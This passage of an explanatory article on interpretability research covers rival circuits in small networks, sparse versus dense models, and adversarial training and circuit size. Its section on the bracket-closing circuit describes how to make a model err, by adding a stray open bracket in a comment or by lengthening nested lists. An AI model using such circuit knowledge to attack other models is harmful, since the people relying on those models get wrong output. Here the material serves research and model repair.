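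Other studies have found the same problem at smaller scales. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked every candidate explanation in very small networks and found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In three small language models, Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons that could change the answer to a question and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

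Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, rival circuits arise from superposition. Weight sparsity is meant to reduce superposition, so it might also reduce the number of rivals. It doesn't eliminate them, since Drori's pruning runs on the same weight-sparse model yielded circuits for at least two different rules.

This also makes it hard to say whether a sparse model works the same way as a dense one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds to predict the next step of a proof. The two models seemed to rely on mostly the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but the overlap was much smaller when the researchers broke ties at random. The models' circuits shared few connections.

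### Using a circuit to fool the model

A stricter test of a circuit is whether researchers can use it to predict something new about the full model. Gao and colleagues applied this test to a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A second head makes the model produce two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

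The model uses an average rather than a count, which suggests two ways to cause errors. One is to put a stray open bracket in a comment before the list. This raises the average, and the model did close a simple list with two brackets. The other is to make a nested list very long, which lowers the average. Two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.025 over 80, less than the 0.05 from a single open bracket in 20 tokens. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with only one bracket, and its errors tracked the fall in the averaged signal. Because the prediction held without any pruning, it answers Drori's objection for this part of the circuit.

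Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake on long lists, so weight sparsity helped people find the weakness but didn't prevent it. Someone could use this knowledge to repair a model, for example by training it on longer lists, or to attack one. Gao and colleagues didn't report whether their sparse models resist attacks better than dense ones in general, and the experiments on pruned networks gave mixed results on that question.

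Some evidence suggests that robustness can make a network easier to read. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 on the same text, one normally and one against attacks on its internal representation of each token. The table shows how many edges a circuit needed to reproduce a given share of each model's performance on a task like the one with Mary and John.

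| Share of performance reproduced | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The more robust model had much smaller circuits, but only when the circuits had to reproduce nearly all of the model's performance. Both models had dense weights, and the experiment varied robustness and measured circuit size, so it doesn't show that making a network more readable would make it more robust.
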